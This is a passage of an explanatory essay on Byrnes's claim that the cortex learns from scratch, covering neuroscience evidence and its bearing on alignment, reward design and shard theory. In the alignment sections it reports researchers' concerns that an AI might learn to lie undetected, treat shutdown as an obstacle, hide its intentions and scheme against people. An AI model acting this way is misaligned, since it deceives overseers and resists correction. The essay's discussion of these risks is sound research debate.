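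Kirchner pointed to the orderly maps in sensory areas and the wiring between layers of the cortex. Connections from layer 4, a major input layer, reach specific parts of the cells in layers 2 and 3, and neighbouring connections tend to be active together. Because learning might have produced this order, he also cited animals whose eyelids experimenters had sewn shut. Cells in their visual cortex still respond to lines at some angles more than others (orientation selectivity), and the inputs from the two eyes are already separate. He added that animals can more or less find their way around as soon as their eyes open.

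Byrnes replied that a system can have innate tendencies and still start from random weights, as convolutional networks do. He also asked whether the cells would be orientation-selective without retinal waves. These waves make neighbouring cells in the retina fire together, much as a moving object would, so an animal with closed eyelids may already have had plenty to learn from.

Kirchner replied that blocking retinal waves disrupts the visual cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. He also described mice without the beta-2 gene, which still have retinal waves, but the waves are less well coordinated across space and time. These mice fail to track moving stripes, and the cells in their visual cortex respond to abnormal regions of the visual field.

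This evidence supports Byrnes's view more than Kirchner's. The mutant mice have waves, so the pattern of the activity seems to matter as well as its presence, as one would expect if the cortex learns from it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a circuit could start out well ordered and need patterned activity to keep or refine that order. Even if Byrnes is right, the genome builds the retina that produces the waves, so the cortex learns about edges indirectly from the genome. Orientation selectivity would then count as learned in Byrnes's sense even though it is innate in the ordinary sense.

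In his last reply, Kirchner argued that innate information can start in the architecture, the learning rule or the initial weights, and can then move from one to another. In an extreme case, an innate learning rule could start by setting every weight to its adult value. He therefore saw little point in insisting that the initial weights contain no innate information. Learning in the brain also removes connections and creates new ones, so architecture and weights are less separate than in a computer. He thought that Byrnes had described an abstract learning system without showing that its parts correspond to parts of the brain.

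### Whether the claim can still be tested

A learning algorithm's output depends on its data. A rule that set every weight to its adult value would produce the same result whatever signals the brain received, though it would technically meet Byrnes's definition if he counted it as learning. Researchers can therefore test the hypothesis by removing the data. If the cortex becomes useful even when no activity has passed through it, it did not learn to be useful. This test also avoids Kirchner's problem about initialisation, because researchers only need to compare brains that had activity during development with brains that did not.

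*Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) describes an experiment in which Barabási and colleagues blocked all neural activity in fish during development. As soon as activity returned, the fish could swim and respond appropriately to visual stimuli. This is strong evidence that development alone can build useful circuits. It doesn't contradict Byrnes's claim, because he expects such behaviour to come from the brainstem, including the fish's version of the superior colliculus. To challenge his claim, researchers would have to silence a mammal's cortex and its inputs, including retinal waves, and then find that the cortex itself did something useful as soon as activity resumed.

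Computer simulations add a further complication. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved artificial networks for their ability to learn. In each generation, they trained every network for a while and selected the best performers. The offspring inherited their parents' weights from before that training, with small random changes.

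After 2,000 generations of this on a pole-balancing task, the networks still performed no better than untrained ones. They kept the pole up for about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, compared with about 7 for an untrained network. The evolved networks also began badly on a second task, learning the attributes of plants and animals, but 4,000 generations of evolution reduced the training they needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148. In its assessment, the journal eLife calls the evidence incomplete and questions how far the method differs from earlier models.

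If the result holds up, a network can produce useless outputs without having random weights. These networks would fit Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch even though evolution had tuned their weights. So showing that a young cortex does nothing useful would not settle whether, as he also suggests, it starts from random weights "or something equivalent". To test that, researchers would also have to examine the early connections, or find out whether the cortex learns some things much faster than its layout and learning rule can explain.

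Recordings from infants provide more direct evidence about the human cortex, but none has yet ruled out learning. Marco Buiatti and colleagues (2019) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of babies one to four days old. An upright face-like pattern produced a stronger response than the same pattern upside down, apparently from cortical areas that overlap with those adults use for faces. This would count against Byrnes's claim if the response appeared before the babies had seen any faces, did not depend on a signal from the midbrain, and helped the babies in some way.

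Cliona O'Doherty, Rhodri Cusack and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 awake two-month-olds and found that their visual cortex already distinguished between categories of object. This is weak evidence against Byrnes's claim, because the infants had had two months of visual experience. A similar result in newborns with almost no visual experience would be much stronger evidence.

Researchers reported in 2025 that human brain organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from stem cells, fire in structured sequences without receiving any sensory input. Byrnes's hypothesis allows innate structure, so this finding would count against it only if the sequences also did something useful before any learning.

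Taken strictly, the hypothesis would fail if even one small part of the cortex did a useful job without learning, but Byrnes allows for minor exceptions. When another commenter suggested that a mostly learning circuit might contain some hardwired predictors, he thought this unlikely but said that it would change little, because learning would still supply more than 99.99% of the information in the adult network. This position is reasonable, but it means that critics need to find either many exceptions or an important one.

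### Innate responses to smell

Smell may be such an exception, and Byrnes raised the problem himself in *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy* (2023). Animals avoid the odours of certain predators even if they have never met one. On his account, the signal for such an odour must reach the hypothalamus or brainstem without passing through the cortex or any other part that learns from scratch. Vision, taste and the other senses have such routes, but he had trouble finding one for smell.

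The first stage of smell processing does not conflict with Byrnes's claim. Sensory cells in the nose send signals to the olfactory bulb, where each relay cell receives input from just one type of odour receptor. A given predator's smell should therefore excite the same relay cells in every member of the species, and the genome could in principle connect those cells to an avoidance circuit. But most descriptions of the next stage mention only routes into regions that Byrnes had assigned to the Learning Subsystem, including the cortex and the amygdala.

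Byrnes found one paper, Russo et al. (2018), that reported a direct connection from the bulb to the hypothalamus in rats, though one sentence in the paper seems to contradict this. The cells involved produce ghrelin, a hormone linked to hunger, so they probably deal with food rather than predators. Byrnes gave a 50% chance that such direct connections exist, a 60% chance that after further study he would move the medial amygdala to the Steering Subsystem, and a 20% chance that the answer was something else. More than one of these could be true.

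He was more hopeful in later updates to the post. He had learned of an unusual group of structures in the rodent olfactory bulb that seem to receive signals about predator odours and pheromones and connect to a region he already counted as part of the Steering Subsystem. He had also found a second report, from 2012, of a direct connection to the hypothalamus. In *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* (2025), he wrote that he was still "mildly confused" but had learned enough to move on.

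The post doesn't discuss the posterolateral cortical amygdala, which is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's claim than the medial amygdala is. He could reclassify the medial amygdala without much damage to the claim, because he thinks it resembles the striatum and admits he knows little about it. But he says the whole cortex learns from scratch, and the cortical amygdala is part of the cortex. The Simons Foundation's *Surprising Codes for Innate Behavior* links this region to innate responses to odours, such as a baby mouse's flight from the smell of a fox, and links the nearby piriform cortex to learned responses. In 2014, Cory Root and colleagues reported that silencing the cortical amygdala in mice disrupted innate attraction and aversion to odours.

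Datta Lab's *How are Odors Linked to Innate Behaviors?* (2017) describes the first systematic recordings from the cortical amygdala in living animals, made by Giuliano Iurilli. The region represented odours in much the same way as the piriform cortex, although the two receive very different patterns of wiring from the olfactory bulb. A commentary on the work, *Labeled as Innate, but Not Innately Labeled* (2017), notes that the cells showed no special coding for whether a smell was good or bad. Byrnes could say that the region looks more like a learning area than a set of hardwired alarms. But the cells that receive its signals might still be wired from the start to treat some patterns as signs of danger.

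Smell is a better test than vision because experimenters can ensure that an animal has never encountered an odour before. They could find cells in the cortical amygdala that respond to a predator's smell on first exposure, and silence only those cells. If the animal then failed to avoid the smell, even though every direct route from the olfactory bulb to the hypothalamus and brainstem still worked, an unlearned response would depend on the cortex. Byrnes would then have to show that the cells only assist a response that starts elsewhere, or accept that at least one part of the cortex does not learn from scratch.

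## What alignment researchers infer from the claim

Alignment researchers try to build AI that has the aims its designers intended. Byrnes studies neuroscience more because of this problem than out of curiosity about the brain. He is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do anything people can do, including projects that take years, without human help. His series is about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical form of AGI that would work on the same principles as the brain.

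### Goals inside an unlabelled world-model

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes argues as follows:

1. A brain-like AGI would build its model of the world during training. The model would hold a vast amount of information, from the usual colour of tyres to tricks for solving equations. None of it would carry labels, because no person put it there.
2. The goals people might want to give the AGI, such as curing Alzheimer's disease or acting ethically, involve abstract concepts. Those concepts would be somewhere inside the model, or, early in training, would not exist yet.
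3. Programmers who write the code before training therefore cannot refer to them. No variable called "Alzheimer's disease" exists for a line of code to point to.

Byrnes thinks evolution faced the same obstacle. Genes that made people want as many descendants as possible might have spread widely. But on his hypothesis, the genome can't specify which neurons will represent "descendants", just as it can't specify which will represent a swooping hawk, and some people never form the concept of descendants.

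The three numbered steps apply to any AI that starts from random weights, whether or not the human cortex also learns from scratch. If the cortex does, and innate drives still influence what people want, then the brain contains a working solution that researchers could study. If evolution instead gives the cortex some ready-made concepts, the brain may have partly avoided the problem and would be a poorer guide.

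Another option is to wait until the AGI has learned the concepts and then look for them. Interpretability researchers already look for concepts inside trained networks. Byrnes supports their work but doubts that it is enough. Some knowledge may be hard to describe, such as the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming. Even if people could decode any single entry in the model, there would be millions of entries, and they would keep changing as the AGI learned. A company that kept pausing its AGI for inspection would fall behind a less careful competitor. These are good reasons to expect inspection to be slow and incomplete, but they don't rule out finding the few concepts that matter most.

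### Thought Assessors

In Byrnes's account, the brain's solution relies on learned circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each uses the current thought in the cortex to predict one thing that the Steering Subsystem (the innate part of the brain) is about to do. He suggests there are hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and related structures.

Byrnes works out the case of laughter in some detail in *A Theory of Laughter* (revised 2024). He adopts the common view that laughter evolved as a signal of play, like a dog's play bow, to show a playmate that a mock fight isn't real. He proposes that a small group of neurons, probably in the hypothalamus, triggers laughter when it receives some evidence of danger together with stronger evidence of safety. Tickling provides both, because a touch on a vulnerable part of the body startles the child while they are with someone familiar.

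A Thought Assessor for laughter would receive signals from many neurons in the cortex, and at first its predictions would be useless. Each time the innate circuit made the child laugh, the Thought Assessor would strengthen the inputs that helped predict the laugh and weaken the rest. Over the years it would come to respond to learned patterns, such as a friend's teasing. Its output would travel to the Steering Subsystem along a connection that the genome had specified in advance. The Steering Subsystem could accept the prediction or override it based on its own sensory input, and its response would then train the Thought Assessor further.

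In this scheme, the genome specifies what each circuit should predict and where the prediction goes, and learning finds the right neurons, so the genome never has to locate a concept. Other Thought Assessors would predict the innate danger and safety signals themselves, and Byrnes uses these predictions to explain jokes. In one joke, a hunter phones the emergency services to say that his friend is dead. The operator tells him to make sure first, and then hears a shot. Byrnes thinks the listener switches between the idea of a medical emergency and the idea of a hunt. One idea produces the danger signal and the other the safety signal, and the two signals overlap because they take a second or two to fade.

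Some evidence fits this account. Rats play almost normally after surgeons remove their cortex, so the basic machinery of play must lie below it. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of a learning centre. Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay on Byrnes's work, takes this as a hint that brains train many separate predictors. He also reports that researchers have found the laughter circuits in tickled rats. Byrnes, more cautiously, cites a study that located a midbrain area associated with rat laughter, but says he can't identify the neurons that combine the evidence of danger and safety.

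Byrnes also admits that a critic could fairly accuse him of special pleading, since he could explain away many counterexamples by pointing to other innate signals he left out. But he has dropped one part of the theory, the requirement for evidence of being in a social situation, partly because a reader with autism said it did not match their experience.

Laughter is easier to explain than the sting of a remark that implies an acquaintance thinks you are stupid, which Byrnes considers in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025). No innate detector could recognise such a remark, and a Thought Assessor can't learn to recognise it without some innate reaction to learn from. He suggests that imagining another person's feeling weakly activates the Thought Assessors for the same feeling in oneself. The Steering Subsystem would then receive a faint signal of what the other person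 feels, and innate circuits could respond with sympathy, pride or envy. He accepts that if no explanation of this kind works, the cortex may not learn from scratch.

### Why the reward function matters

If programmers can't write an AGI's goals directly, they can still write its reward function, the rule that sets how much reward it receives in each situation. The AGI's goals would then develop from those rewards through reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes uses the game-playing program AlphaZero to illustrate how much depends on this small piece of code. Swapping the signs in its reward function, which gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, would make AlphaZero very good at losing instead of winning.

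It is hard to write a rule that produces honesty or kindness. Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because the program can apply it only when it detects a lie. An AI could avoid the penalty by becoming a better liar. In Byrnes's model, human rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking, because Thought Assessors pass on information about thoughts. That may be why people can feel guilty about a lie that nobody will ever discover.

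Today, engineers who dislike what an AI agent does can switch it off, adjust the reward and try again. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes predicts that this will work well until an AI can plan around it. An AI with the wrong goals would treat being switched off as an obstacle, and might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. So he wants researchers to work out good reward functions beforehand. He complains that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

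The companion post *Reward Function Design* describes human social instincts as an apparent proof that some reward functions do not produce ruthless agents. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because people are compassionate only some of the time and live among others of roughly equal power. Marblestone warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to an artificial superintelligence.

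### Shard theory

Like Byrnes, the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner build on learning from scratch. Shard theory, their 2022 account of how people come to have values, rests on three assumptions. The first is that most of "the circuits in the brain are learned from scratch", meaning that they are "mostly randomly initialized and not mostly genetically hard-coded". The other two are that the brain learns to predict its inputs and that it learns from reward.

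A shard is a learned influence on decisions, built up by past rewards and active in certain contexts. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a researcher, gives the example of friendship in its 2022 summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. Someone tells a joke, sees a friend smile and receives an innate reward. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to visit the friend. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, which favours plans that involve friends whenever friends are relevant. Different shards compete to influence which plan the person chooses, and the person's values consist of these influences. The genome supplies only what Pope and Turner call "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry".

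### Genome inaccessibility

The argument that genes must work indirectly comes from Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), which credits discussions with Pope and a related post by Byrnes. Turner imagines trying to build an AI that values trees. Before training, nobody knows which circuits will encode "tree", so nobody can write a program that checks how many trees the AI believes there are. He argues that the genome has the same problem with human concepts, so it cannot specify a circuit that activates exactly when a person thinks about death and then produces fear.

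Turner's claim covers many other thoughts, including thoughts about family, cheating on a partner, seeking power and another person's status. It does not cover the senses, so Turner does not object to innate detectors such as the midbrain circuit for faces that Byrnes describes.

Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

- People can overcome the inaccessibility of learned concepts in AI, and the genome has already overcome it in the brain.
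- The genome has a solution that people cannot copy for AI.
- The genome cannot directly detect most of the interesting things that go on in human minds.

Turner argues for the last. One objection is that brains develop in similar ways, so the concept of a person might end up in much the same place in everyone, relative to the areas that detect edges and shapes, and an innate circuit could check that place. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the cortex. The circuit would check the wrong place in their brains, and they would lose whatever concern for others it normally provides. Since blind people do care about others, he infers that the circuit either doesn't exist or isn't an important reason why people care.

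This is a strong argument against a circuit that relies on location, but, as Turner acknowledges, it doesn't rule out other kinds of circuit. One commenter suggested that the genome could in effect store a few examples of a tree and, once the brain had developed, connect to whichever neuron responded to them most strongly, wherever it was.

Turner originally put the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events at 4%. He raised it to about 8% after talking to Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, and lowered it to 3% in August 2022. He lowered it partly because of the psychologist Daniel Lehrman's criticism, made in the 1950s, of the word "innate". Newly hatched chicks seem to peck by instinct, but Lehrman pointed to research that traced pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg. The example shows that an apparent instinct can develop from earlier behavior.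 But it has little bearing on whether genes can detect an abstract concept, because pecking doesn't involve one.

In a footnote, Turner calls learning from scratch a "sufficient condition" for his argument, but he doesn't consider it necessary. For example, evolution could give the visual cortex useful edge detectors, and the genome might still be unable to locate the concept of death. Evidence against Byrnes's hypothesis would therefore weaken Turner's argument without refuting it.

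### Heritable values

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller disputed shard theory's first assumption, that cortical circuits start out mostly random. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. Political attitudes and some other values are partly heritable, and their heritability increases with age. Miller also cited brain-imaging studies that found heritable patterns across the cortex in myelin, the fatty coating that speeds signals along nerve fibres. He thought these findings directly contradicted the assumption.

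Byrnes answered that genes can influence values through the reward function. He imagined a girl, Alice, whose innate rewards would make arguments for authoritarianism appeal to her. As a sheltered child she never hears such arguments, so she doesn't hold authoritarian views. By adulthood she has met many people and read widely, so she has had the chance to hear the arguments and be persuaded. On this account, heritability should increase with age, even though no gene encodes a political opinion.

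Turner had given a similar answer to an earlier commenter. Mathematical ability is heritable too, but evolution is unlikely to have built circuits for mathematics, which our ancestors had little use for. Genes might instead affect how fast certain areas learn, or the statistics of how neurons connect locally before learning begins. Engineers likewise choose how widely a network's random starting weights vary, which affects how well it learns. On myelination, shard theory's defenders replied that Miller had misread the assumption, which concerns only *local* randomness.

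These replies rebut the claim of a contradiction. Heritability shows that genes make a difference but not how, and a pattern of myelin looks more like a setting than a stored idea. Miller's evidence is harder to reconcile with the description of the reward circuitry as "crude". If rewards explain why values are heritable, the reward circuits must differ between people in many ways, and each difference must reliably push learning in a particular direction.

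### Concepts tied to bodily signals

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected that Turner had ignored the order in which brains evolved. Long before the cortex existed, animals had innate circuits that controlled hormones, heart rate and other bodily functions. Kulveit argues that evolution connected the newer areas to these circuits through signals from inside the body. The cortex learns to predict those signals along with everything else, so its concepts come already attached to the older circuits. For example, just thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon starts a bodily fear response. In this way, he says, the genome can "access" many of the beliefs that matter for survival.

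Turner agreed that he should have discussed this. But he asked how anyone knows that the genome gains meaningful access to abstract concepts, and said he knew of no evidence that would justify confidence.

Kulveit proposes a mechanism close to Byrnes's, in which a learned concept acquires emotional force because something in the brain has learned to predict an innate reaction. Byrnes attributes this learning to specialised circuits, each with its own target and its own connection to the Steering Subsystem, whereas Kulveit thinks the cortex's general tendency to predict accounts for most of it. Byrnes therefore still sees a puzzle about how social instincts get started, while Kulveit thinks little remains to explain.

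Neither mechanism gives the genome the kind of detector that Turner had in mind. An innate circuit that receives a prediction of fear cannot distinguish thoughts of death from thoughts of a spider or an exam. Turner's narrow claim therefore still holds. But the objection shows that it matters less than it first seems to, because genes can influence how people react to a concept without encoding a detector for it.

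### Opposite forecasts

Byrnes and Pope both start from the claim that the brain mostly learns from scratch, but they expect very different outcomes from AI. In March 2023, Pope put the chance of "doom", an AI catastrophe that ends humanity, at around 5%. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes calls estimates below 50% "bizarrely over-optimistic". He expects that, without a conceptual breakthrough, future AI will scheme against people and not care whether they live or die.

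Pope is optimistic partly because he rejects an analogy between AI training and human evolution. Some pessimists predict that AI will suddenly become far more capable and slip out of control, a "sharp left turn" they compare to the rapid growth of human abilities over a short stretch of evolutionary time. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this growth had a cause peculiar to evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and natural selection changes the next generation only slightly. Once people could pass on what they had learned, progress sped up enormously. AI training doesn't lose its results in this way, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump.

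He prefers to compare AI training with what one person learns in a lifetime, and AXRP (2023), a podcast interview with him, presents this comparison as the core of shard theory. Learning from scratch makes the comparison more natural because it means a child's brain, like a new network, gets its abilities from training. The comparison is also hopeful because, as Turner points out, people are the only general intelligence known to develop human-compatible values. Turner argues that researchers should therefore find out which rewards produce those values and give AI the same rewards.

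Byrnes also wants to learn from human rewards, but he thinks they are much harder to imitate. He believes that kindness depends on particular innate circuits that nobody yet understands, and that an AGI without some equivalent would be indifferent to people. Rodent studies give his view some support, since researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting and other social behaviour.

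He also expects a good upbringing to have little lasting effect. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after it left its training environment, much as grown children drop habits that suited only their parents' home. Its reward function and the real world would then determine its behaviour. The forecasts therefore differ on how specific the rewards must be and how long the effects of early training last, and the learning-from-scratch claim does not resolve either question.

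### Language models

The two also have different kinds of AI in mind. Byrnes aims *Foom & Doom 2* particularly at optimists who focus on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. He grants that these models mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way. He thinks this is because they get most of their abilities by imitating human writing, which a brain-like AGI would not do. He expects the field to return eventually to agents that learn mainly from reward, and names Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and David Silver as prominent researchers who expect the same.

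Byrnes restated this position in January 2026, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He wrote that language models were far from able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He also argued that imitation, the source of their good behaviour, limits how far they can go beyond what people already know. AI models have become much more capable since then, so his assessment of language models is the part of his case that most needs updating. He expected superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but added that it might come sooner or later.

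Many AI researchers disagree with Byrnes about the route to AGI and believe that a large enough language model could get there without continuous learning or a separate world-model. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to Byrnes, writes that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain "doesn't have much to tell us about AI safety".

That may concede slightly too much, because developers also use reinforcement learning to shape language models. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* pointed out that some developers write a document describing how a model should behave and have a second language model score the first model's answers against it. Such a reward can refer to honesty by name, because the second model has already learned the concept from human writing. This avoids the problem of specifying an unlabelled concept, but only to the extent that the second model's concept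 of honesty matches the developers' and it can distinguish an honest answer from a convincing lie.
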